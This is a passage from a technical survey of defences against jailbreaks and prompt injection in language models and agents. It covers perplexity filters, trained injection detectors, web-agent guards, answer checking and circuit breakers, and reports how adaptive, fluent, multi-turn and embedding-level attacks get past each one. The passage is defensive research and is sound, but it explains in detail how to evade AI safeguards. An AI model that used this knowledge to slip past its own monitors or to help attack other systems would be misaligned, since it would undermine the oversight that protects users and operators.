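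A stricter perplexity limit blocks more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit until only 95% of real text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But that limit would also reject about 50,000 of every million harmless prompts, compared with about 1,000 at the original setting.

The extra computation needed to make an attack fluent thus protects some models a little and others hardly at all. Since looking up pairs takes almost no computation, a service may still want the filter to stop people who paste in old attack strings, though it will not stop someone who knows about it and can spare a few more minutes of computing.

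*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap for prompt injections against agents, which are models that can use software tools. With a perplexity filter in place, strings optimised without regard to it succeeded in 24% of cases on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 22% on one built on Llama-3-8B. Strings adapted to the filter succeeded in 76% and 61%. On the Llama agent, adapting the strings to a paraphrasing defence raised their success rate from 8% to 54%.

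### Attacks in ordinary prose

An attacker who writes ordinary prose has no odd pairs to remove. If attacks and harmless prompts have the same perplexity distribution, a filter's recall equals its false positive rate at any threshold. A filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts then catches 0.1% of attacks. With 100 attacks in a million prompts, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and most likely catch no attacks.

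A language model that estimates the probability of text more accurately would not help a perplexity filter catch fluent attacks, because those attacks are probable text. To distinguish a fluent attack from an equally probable harmless prompt, a detector needs other evidence, such as examples of attacks or the target model's answer.

In two recent papers, perplexity filters had almost no effect on attack success rates. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), three attacks that write readable prompts succeeded on 57%, 76% and 45% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, with a limit of ten queries each. A perplexity filter based on GPT-2 left all three rates unchanged. A filter that checked the model's answers cut them to between 1% and 4%, although the attackers had not adapted to it. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), an attack on a question-answering agent succeeded in 54.6% of cases without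 a perplexity filter and 54.2% with one. On a medical-records agent, the rate was 64.0% either way.

*Breaking the Assumptions* tested 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. Unlike the results for PRS, these involved no attempt by the attackers to evade the filter.

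Perplexity filters still catch gibberish prompts, such as those GCG produces. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from GCG and three readable attacks and discarded those with the highest perplexity. Raising the share discarded from 10% to 20% removed another 211 GCG prompts but only five from the other three attacks combined.

### Harmless text that looks unusual

People who write in a language that is rare in a perplexity filter's corpus may be the most likely to trigger it. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into 12 languages and measured how many the pair-counting filter rejected. The requests were harmful but contained no attack, so the rejection rates suggest how the filter would treat plain sentences in each language.

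In English, the filter rejected one request out of 300. It rejected 69% in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian and 52% in both Czech and Polish. The rates were lower but still high in languages closer to English, at 38% in French, 29% in German and 26% in Spanish. The filter rejected only 1% in Russian, 0.3% in Japanese and none in Chinese or Korean.

The corpus was officially English-only, though it contained some text in other languages. The filter also used a tokeniser (software that splits text into tokens) built mainly for English. Finnish and Hungarian have long words made of many parts, and such a tokeniser cuts these words into fragments that rarely occur together in English text. Boreiko and colleagues recommend a more balanced corpus and tokenisers that suit each language.

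Typing errors can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because they also break words into unusual fragments. A message with one typo will usually stay under a limit as loose as 38,276, but one with several close together may exceed it.

A broader corpus is only a partial remedy, because each kind of text that a filter accepts for the sake of legitimate users also gives attackers more material. Boreiko and colleagues included code in their corpus so that the filter would treat programmers' prompts as normal. When they traced the pairs in successful adapted attacks back to the corpus, they found that PRS and GCG relied on pairs from code against most of the models they examined.

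### Poisoned documents

Several of the latest tests concern retrieval systems, which find documents related to a user's question and give both to the model. An attacker who can add a page to the collection, for instance by editing a public wiki, can influence the answer. Many of these planted pages contain false information rather than hidden instructions, so they are not strictly prompt injections, but researchers have tried the same filters on them.

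*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) describes poisoned documents that make a model refuse harmless questions. Older attacks of this kind used optimised strings or blunt instructions, and their documents had clearly higher perplexity under GPT-2 than clean ones. The new documents read like encyclopedia or legal text, and their perplexity overlapped with that of clean documents.

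How much the perplexity of poisoned and clean text overlaps depends on the collection. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how well perplexity separated their poisoned documents from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.548 for general questions, little better than guessing, and 0.760 for questions that require several facts. For financial questions it was 0.197, because the poisoned documents were more fluent than the genuine ones. A defender could reverse the filter for financial questions and flag the most fluent text, but the reversed filter would have an AUROC of only 0.240 on questions that require several facts.

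A filter also needs more than a difference in average perplexity. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found a mean perplexity of 55 for poisoned documents and 32 for clean ones on one data set, and 65 and 45 on another. The distributions still overlapped so much that any simple threshold would have missed many poisoned documents or flagged many clean ones. Where perplexity separates the two, the attacker may be able to remove the difference with little effort. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), malicious text stood out until one simple change made it score as more fluent than the clean documents.

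### Paraphrasing when the meaning is the attack

Paraphrasing removes a meaningless suffix, but a faithful paraphrase preserves an attack that lies in the prompt's meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a defence that rewrites a prompt several times and takes a vote. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 16.0% with it. That rise is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. On the two models that were already vulnerable without the defence, the rates rose from 24% to 32% and from 56% to 62.5%.

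In retrieval systems, defenders have mostly paraphrased the user's question rather than the poisoned document, hoping that the reworded search will not find that document. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2 on three collections of questions. The share of questions that the attack blocked fell from 68.5% to 43.8% on one collection, but only from 76.3% to 74.1% on another, and it rose from 94.5% to 95.4% on the third. They suggest that rewording can sometimes bring a question closer to the poisoned document.

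Yang and colleagues saw a modest drop, from 72.2% to 63.8%, and Zhang and colleagues saw drops of one to six percentage points. *Confundo* (2026) compared rewording the question, the retrieved documents, and both, and found that rewording both gave the strongest protection. This requires running a paraphraser over every document the system retrieves.

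## Trained prompt detectors when the attacker adapts

Perplexity filters miss fluent attacks, so developers have also trained classifiers on examples of attacks, hoping they would learn what attacks have in common beyond odd wording. Meta, Google and the security company Protect AI offer such detectors, which a business can put in front of its model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, including four of these detectors, to learn what happens when a capable attacker designs an attack around the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

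### How a detector learns from examples

Most of these detectors start from BERT, a family of small language models that read a whole text at once and summarise it as a vector. Developers add a final layer that turns the vector $h(x)$ for a text $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

Developers fine-tune a BERT model on texts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. If $p(x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that text $x$ is an attack, the penalty is $-\log p(x)$ for an attack and $-\log(1-p(x))$ for a harmless text. An attack that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes change the weights most. Training adjusts BERT itself as well as the output layer's weights $w$ and bias $b$, so the detector can pick up any feature that separates the two sets of examples.

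Meta's PromptGuard is a typical detector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first version, which had 86 million parameters and separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta concluded at the time that it generalised well to new kinds of data. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions and labels text only as benign or malicious. Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks and recommends further fine-tuning on data from the application it will protect. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents Prompt Guard 2 as one of the safeguards Meta uses in production, alongside a monitor of the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code.

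PromptGuard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises splitting longer inputs and scanning the pieces in parallel. This prevents a long document from diluting an attack, but it gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each piece independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of at least one.

### Words that set off the alarm

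Some features that separate attacks from harmless text in the training data are unreliable elsewhere. Many known injections tell the model to ignore something, so a detector may learn to treat the word "ignore" as evidence of an attack. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) found that Protect AI's detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

One test of false positives used 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three words that are common in attacks. Four open detectors, including Protect AI's and the first PromptGuard, each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly and so wrongly flagged more than 40% as attacks, though ordinary traffic contains far fewer such words.

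Li and Liu then built their own detector, later renamed PIGuard. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, adding generated examples in formats that public collections rarely cover, such as spreadsheets and log files. They then tested the trained detector on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing such tokens and added these to the training data. The resulting detector's average accuracy was above 83% across harmless texts, attacks and harmless texts with trigger words.

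If a detector relies on particular words, attackers can also leave those words out to avoid detection. A test on old attacks may not reveal this weakness, because those attacks still contain the words.

### Twelve defences and a well-equipped attacker

Besides the four detectors, Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that add protective wording to the prompt, three that fine-tune the model, and two that rely on information hidden from the attacker. None of the twelve was an activation probe, and only circuit breakers, which also failed, reshape activations. The results therefore cannot be used to rank text-side against activation-side defences.

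Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with white-box access and attackers with black-box access, either with or without numerical scores from the model. They assumed every attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand attack at all rather than how much computation it would take to break.

The detectors were tested on prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent does tasks such as managing calendars, booking travel and sending messages. Each of the 80 test cases paired a user's task with an attacker's task. An automated attacker used another language model to propose injections and could query the protected agent up to 800 times per case. It received the agent's responses, the detector's confidence score and whether the detector had raised a flag. An attack counted as successful if the agent did the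 attacker's task, whether or not it also finished the user's.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place.

### Four detectors under attack

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers. Google has not published how its detector, Model Armor, works. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except in the last column, which gives results for the adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo.

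| Detector | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to succeed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results on Gemini as above 90% for every detector except PIGuard, which was the most resistant. PIGuard had stopped the fixed attack completely, so a developer relying on that test would have expected no successful attacks at all. The median number of queries was also small. PromptGuard raised it from 13 to 21, which would hardly deter an attacker who can automate the queries. (The medians leave out cases in which the attack never succeeded.)

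Changing the agent's model sometimes mattered more than adding a detector. GPT-5 Mini with no detector resisted the adaptive attack about as well as Gemini with PIGuard. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini did not lower the attack's success rate, while adding Model Armor or PIGuard did. Protect AI's figures are not quite comparable with the others, because Nasr and colleagues left out cases in which its detector removed the secret the attacker wanted after mistaking it for an attack.

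PIGuard's resistance came with a drop in completed tasks, to about half the number the agent completed without a detector. This is surprising for a detector designed to reduce false alarms. The format of the text may partly explain it. AgentDojo's tools return structured records, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that changing only the format can alter a detector's false positive rate. The paper recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs and counting the tasks those alarms block.

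PromptGuard, by contrast, left the agent nearly as useful as before, but even the fixed attack got past it most of the time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reported that both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 did better, catching more than half of the injections on each of two agent benchmarks with almost no false positives. A detector's recall on fixed attacks evidently depends a good deal on which attacks the tester chooses. The same paper treats its detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the detector would lower them.

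### People and automated search

Contestants beat every challenge in the contest, including those with detectors. Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated attacker on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, which covered several models and all the defences they had tested in AgentDojo. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%.

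The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and a single success was enough, whereas the automated attacker had one run of up to 800 queries. Its results varied a lot between runs, so it would probably have done better with several independent runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the automated attacker outperformed the other two.

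The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. A filter that can only block text is unlikely to have made the attacks stronger, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they submitted. Nasr and colleagues note that many submissions may have come from beginners or people repeating the same submission.

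### Injections that read like routine instructions

Many of the successful injections did not look harmful and made no open attempt to override the user. They read like the notes and procedures that fill ordinary workplace documents. A detector that sees only the text can do no better than rank inputs by the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

which is high for wording that is much commoner in attacks than in harmless text. An attacker can lower the ratio by choosing wording that is common in harmless documents. Retraining the detector on the new attacks raises the top of the fraction, but the bottom stays the same, because people go on writing such sentences for legitimate reasons.

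Suppose an office assistant reads 1,000,000 emails. Of these, 20,000 contain a routine request such as "please send the minutes to the finance team", and 100 contain an injection that looks the same. To catch all 100, the detector must also flag the 20,000 harmless requests. If the office will accept only 1,000 false alarms from emails of this kind, the detector can flag only one in twenty of them and will catch about five injections.

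Telling the model to treat outside text as data does not fully solve this either, because text can mislead the model without containing instructions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model that sorts security alerts and decides which to close. An attacker who saw only the model's verdicts added plausible explanations, with no instructions in them, to parts of the record that a real intruder could control. Of 27 malicious cases that the model had handled correctly, the attacker got 6 closed on the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts.

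A defence can tell an attack from an identical harmless sentence only if it has other information, such as who wrote the text, what the user asked for or what the agent is about to do. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tried judges that were also given the user's task, but these required running a language model of seven or eight billion parameters on every tool output, and the paper did not test them against adaptive attackers.

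### Guards for agents that browse the web

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extended this kind of test to agents that use websites. It tested guards that examine a page's screenshot or text, guards that check each action against the user's task, and warnings added to the agent's prompt. It used two types of agent, both running the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. One worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

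The evaluation used 360 attack pages based on ten real websites. A static attacker used these pages unchanged. An adaptive attacker knew how the guard worked and received its feedback, but could not access its weights and had at most ten attempts per page. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful action before the guard stopped it.

The adaptive attacker succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time against the screenshot agent, across ten defences, and 91.99% against the other agent, across eleven. Most of the defences had already failed against the static pages, where the success rates averaged about 78% and 81% respectively. Guards that relied on a screenshot lacked important evidence, because a screenshot does not show where a button leads.

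Adapting the attack made the most difference where a guard had seemed to work. SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, held the success rate of static attacks to 24.3% on the screenshot agent and 15.9% on the other agent, but adaptive attacks succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time. DeAction, which checks actions, did somewhat better on the other agent, where the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with that agent.

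Zhang and colleagues then retrained a guard called WARD on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from 91.5% to 0% on the screenshot agent and from 87.0% to 0% on the other. But the false positive rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. Retraining seems to have made the guard more likely to flag pop-ups in general, since its false positive rate on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark also rose, from zero to over 40%. The zero success rates appear to come from the static pages, so they do not measure how well the retrained guard would resist a new adaptive attack.

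### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

The layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested in November 2026 originally included a trained classifier that screened each prompt. Only suspicious prompts received extra protection, so that harmless users would be spared its drawbacks. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe. These accounted for 73% of successful attacks on that version of the defence, and Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier.

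The final version applies its defences to every prompt. It marks the user's message as material to handle with caution, adds a reminder of the model's safety rules, and has the same model check its answer separately before the user sees it. Allowing the attacker ten attempts raised the success rate from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Without any defence, the adaptive attack's success rates were 47.7% on Llama and 74.3% on Qwen, so the layered defence still prevented many attacks.

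Most of the defence's advantage over simpler ones came from checking the model's answer. On Qwen, protecting the prompt alone would have let through 18.3% of the fixed attacks, compared with 9.7% when the model also checked its answer. Checking the answer helps because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a visibly harmful answer. But it depends on the model's ability to detect harm in its own writing, which may be why the two models differed so much.

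The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts written to resemble harmful ones, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. The answer check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. Bayoumi and colleagues therefore suggest that a version with less protection on the prompt side might refuse fewer harmless requests.

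### What a fair test should assume

Jain and colleagues proposed limiting how many times an attacker may evaluate the model. In image classification, researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change a picture, so that a person would not notice, but that rule makes little sense for language models because nobody inspects most prompts. A defence that makes attacks require far more evaluations is useful even if attackers can still break it, and researchers can only simulate attackers who make a finite number of evaluations anyway.

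They also gave practical reasons for letting defenders keep the detector and the model's weights secret. OpenAI already kept ChatGPT's weights private, and someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, which makes a crafted prompt unnecessary. They saw resistance to an attacker with full access as a goal to aspire to rather than a reasonable requirement.

Nasr and colleagues make the usual assumption in computer security, that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. They count a defence as secure if breaking it would take an impossible amount of computation, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

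The attacker's budget matters less for these detectors than the argument might suggest. The median successful attack on Gemini with PromptGuard took 21 queries, while Jain and colleagues had allowed 513,000 model evaluations for GCG. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since each of the 21 queries ran a whole agent and the attacker also needed a language model to write the attempts. Even so, an ordinary attacker could run this attack or the one by Bayoumi and colleagues, which took about four minutes per request on one consumer GPU.

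A low limit on attack queries can make a defence look better than it is. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence that traces why an agent called a tool, raised the limit from 200 to 500 queries per case. The higher limit made attacks noticeably more effective against earlier defences, but not against AttriGuard.

The more serious disagreement is about secrecy. The automated attacker used the detector's confidence score, which a company would not normally show to outsiders. However, anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and get scores from a private copy. People in the contest also succeeded without seeing scores or knowing that a detector was there, although they could watch the agent work, which the sender of a malicious email usually cannot. The point about fine-tuning applies mainly to jailbreaks, because someone who plants an injection in an email cannot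 retrain the recipient's model.

Repeated attempts may also give an attacker away. In the alert-sorting experiment, more than 80% of attempts led the model to call the case malicious. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* suggests using these failed attempts as a warning sign. A service that suspends suspicious accounts could in effect impose the limited budget that Jain and colleagues had in mind.

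An attacker might avoid this by practising on a different system first. Zhang and colleagues took attack pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on two other agents protected by the same guards. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%. By contrast, Bayoumi and colleagues took each prompt that had beaten a defence on Qwen and tried it once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. Practising elsewhere may therefore work better against web agents, which were easy to hijack even without adaptation, than against a chatbot that refuses most harmful requests.

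Some researchers now limit their claims instead of arguing over which attacker to assume. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) claims only to detect new attacks that do not adapt. An existing adaptive attack beat its detector on 98% of 50 harmful requests to one model and 94% on another. The detector flagged none of the attacks, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. The paper adds that a detector with a high AUROC can still fail this way, because the attacker only has to find inputs that score below one fixed threshold.

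Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning detectors, which are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A static test is enough for comparing false alarms, since harmless users are not trying to evade anything. Shire and Kim deliberately limited their benchmark to static attacks and left testing against attackers who learn from the detector's responses for a separate evaluation.

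## Circuit breakers

Unlike prompt detectors, circuit breakers change the protected model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that an attacker can word a request in countless ways, but every successful jailbreak ends with the model writing the harmful answer. If developers could disrupt the activations that produce the answer, they would not have to foresee the attack.

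Ordinary safety training teaches a model to open with a refusal, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attack gets past that refusal. Zou and colleagues wanted to remove that ability. They also argued that an attacker has to keep control at every step of a long answer, while a single wrong decision by a prompt detector lets the attack through.

When a circuit breaker works, the answer often turns into gibberish. Unlike a monitor, the circuit breaker does not alert the operator or produce a score to log, and it has no threshold to adjust. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the activations have broken down, so that the service can stop the answer and explain why.

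### Harmful answers and harmless conversations

The version they tested, called representation rerouting, needs two training sets. The first contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which they generated with an uncensored language model. They discarded examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The second set contains text the model should handle as before, such as everyday conversations and harmless prompts that merely look harmful. For Llama-3-8B they added examples of refusals, because leaving these out damaged the model's other abilities.

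Llama-3 was already trained to refuse harmful requests, so when it reads one, its activations are those of a model about to refuse, not of one writing a harmful answer. The harmful requests were therefore deleted from the first set and the answers kept, so that the model reads harmful text without a request to refuse.

### Turning an activation through a right angle

Training starts with two identical copies of the model, one of which stays frozen while the other learns. Both copies read the same text, and the training procedure compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text, let $h$ be the frozen copy's activation at some token and $h'$ the other copy's. The rerouting loss is the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero:

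$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and $h$ was (3, 4), which has length 5. At the start $h'$ is also (3, 4), so the cosine is (9 + 16) / 25 = 1. If training moves $h'$ to (5, 0), the cosine falls to 15 / 25 = 0.6. At (4, −3) it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, because the activation has turned through a right angle. At (−3, −4) the cosine would be −1, but the loss would still be zero, so the loss does not push the activation past a right angle.

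This loss doesn't depend on the activation's length, so (8, −6) also gives zero. Zou and colleagues found that the disrupted activations often grew much longer anyway.

Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a vast range of directions lie at a right angle to the original, compared with only two in two dimensions. The loss does not specify which one to take. The later layers then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, which is presumably why the model produces gibberish rather than a polite refusal.

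For harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h-h'\rVert$$

This penalises changes in length as well as direction. Moving a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds a penalty of 5, although the cosine similarity between the two is 1.

At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{harmless}}$$

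For Llama-3, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150, so the weights on the harmful and harmless losses started close to 10 and 0, were 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 each. Early steps mostly disrupt harmful activations, and later ones put more weight on repairing any damage to harmless ones. The procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU, and the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

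### What the original tests found

Zou and colleagues ran ten tests on HarmBench requests, one of them without an attack. The table shows success rates for six of the tests and the average of all ten.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | The prompt | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | The prompt, with access to the weights | 44.5% | 2.5% |
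| Prefilling | The first words of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | The vectors entering the first layer | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activation editing | The vectors between layers | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The model kept nearly all its abilities. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions in conversation, went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3. It did turn away more harmless requests. Of 500 inoffensive requests from real users, the original model refused 2.2% and the version with circuit breakers 6.2%, counting gibberish as a refusal. (To recognise the gibberish, the researchers measured the perplexity of the answers.)

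They also trained probes on the same two sets and stopped an answer as soon as a probe flagged any token. With the threshold set so that all three methods refused harmless requests at about the same rate, the average attack success rate over five tests was 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them, so the comparison probably overstates how well the probes work.

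Protection depended on which harmful examples were used in training. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted that category well, but training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms. The method also targets content that a model should never produce. If a planted instruction makes an assistant forward an ordinary email to a stranger, the assistant may write nothing harmful in itself, so a circuit breaker trained on harmful text is unlikely to stop the attack.

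Later work confirmed that circuit breakers resist gibberish suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) tested a program, optimised against the ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, that produces adversarial suffixes in bulk. With up to 200 suffixes per request, it got past circuit breakers on that model for only 10 of 520 harmful requests. The paper suggests that the successful suffixes led to activations unlike any in the circuit breakers' training data.

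### Direct access to the input embeddings

Before the first layer, a model looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a fixed list. Someone who types text can use only the vectors on that list, while someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed in any vector and adjust it by tiny amounts.

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) thought a 9.6% success rate was too low for such an attacker, because unlimited attacks of this kind normally succeed every time in other areas of machine learning. A few simple changes to the attack, with no tuning, raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral-7B, the other model in the original tests. When they also allowed up to 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

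The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers, so the result does not show that circuit breakers are unusually weak. It shows that the attack used in the original test was too weak. Schwinn and Geisler call this kind of access unrealistically strong for a proprietary model and see it as relevant mainly to models with public weights. Even for those models, the attack has limited practical importance, since anyone who can download Llama-3 with circuit breakers can also download it without them.

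### Attacks spread over a conversation

The original tests put each attack in a single message, and Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window, with no access to the model's weights or probabilities. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each.

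The human testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests to Llama-3 with circuit breakers, and a successful attempt took 13.9 minutes on average. Six automated single-turn attacks, two of which used the model's weights, together succeeded on only 8.3%. Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing people and machines on these figures, because the two groups had different access and limits. The testers succeeded more often against the other two open defences in the study, at 75.4% and 87.9%, so circuit breakers were the most resistant of the three.

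The testers also attacked Cygnet, a model from the company Gray Swan AI that combines circuit breakers with other changes to its activations. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of zero for every attack on Cygnet except the one on input embeddings, which reached 7.9%. The human testers, who used the company's API, succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Cygnet therefore resisted automated attacks better than the plain circuit-breaker model but resisted human testers less well. The difference may partly reflect which testers worked on which model.

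Several testers disliked using the circuit-breaker model. One reported that a general question about what doctors do could produce gibberish once the answer mentioned disease, and others found that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. These impressions come from people who were trying to break the model, but they suggest that the 6.2% refusal rate may understate the problem for users with medical questions.

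Multi-turn attacks do not need skilled people. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used one language model to attack another in conversations of up to ten turns. They ran 20 conversations for each of ten harmful goals. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, which they contrast with an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks.

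The two figures come from different requests and different judges, so a fairer baseline is Llama-3 without circuit breakers, against which the same conversations succeeded 64.2% of the time. Compared with that baseline, circuit breakers reduced successful attacks by about a sixth, whereas the reduction in the original single-turn tests was nine-tenths. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged the outcomes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it did not always apply their definition of success.

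### The same answer with different activations

To find out why the conversations worked, they carried out five attacks by hand, then fed each final, harmful answer back into the model after different amounts of the conversation that had led to it. The words of the answer stayed the same, so any change in its activations had to come from the earlier text.

They then trained probes on activations from the two sets that Zou and colleagues had used to train the circuit breakers. On unseen single-turn examples, the probe for the circuit-breaker model was 99.9% accurate. It labelled many of the tokens in the harmful answer as harmful when the answer followed a direct request, but labelled most of them as harmless when the answer followed the full conversation. The share labelled harmful usually dropped sharply once the context included one earlier exchange, and tended to keep falling as the researchers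 added more.

Circuit-breaker training disrupted the activations that harmful answers produce in short exchanges, but it mostly did not affect the activations that the same answers produced at the end of these long, innocent-looking conversations. This contradicts the original argument for circuit breakers, which was that a harmful answer has the same internal representation whatever attack produces it.

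When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a whole multi-turn conversation into one user message, the activations hardly changed and the attack generally still worked. This suggests that the important factor is the surrounding text, not the number of turns. Using a single message is not a practical shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write the model's side of the conversation too.

It is less clear what the probe was measuring, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up some other difference between its training examples and long conversations. The attacks also beat Llama-3 without circuit breakers, and its activations shifted similarly, so the finding also helps explain failures of ordinary refusal training.

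### Which attackers could use an API

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues included circuit breakers among the twelve defences they tested and reported a 100% attack success rate against them on HarmBench. The automated attacker was a language model that learned from a score for each attempt. They group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, but the fit is loose because the harmful training set contained more harmful answers than attack prompts. Their objection to such defences still applies, since the set was fixed in advance and the attacker could look for something outside it.

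| Test | What the attacker needs | Success rate | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AmpleGCG-Plus* | Suffixes prepared on the open original model | 2% | Yes |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Direct control of input embeddings | 100% | No |
| Li and colleagues | A chat window and skilled people | 51.7% | Yes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A chat window and a second language model | 54.2% | Yes |
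| Nasr and colleagues | Many attempts, with a score for each | 100% | Yes, if the attacker can score the answers |

An API accepts text, so its customers cannot supply embeddings or edit activations. Prefilling, in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer, was a borderline case in 2024 because some companies allowed it.

Nasr and colleagues relied on scores, which a jailbreaker can get without much difficulty by grading each answer with another model. A circuit breaker does not report when it has stopped an attack, so a provider would need a separate monitor to suspend accounts whose attacks repeatedly fail. Gray Swan had something similar on its public chat page, which ended the conversation when Cygnet's circuit breaker triggered. Its API let the conversation continue, which Li and colleagues found raised the testers' success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

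### Training against a probe that keeps moving

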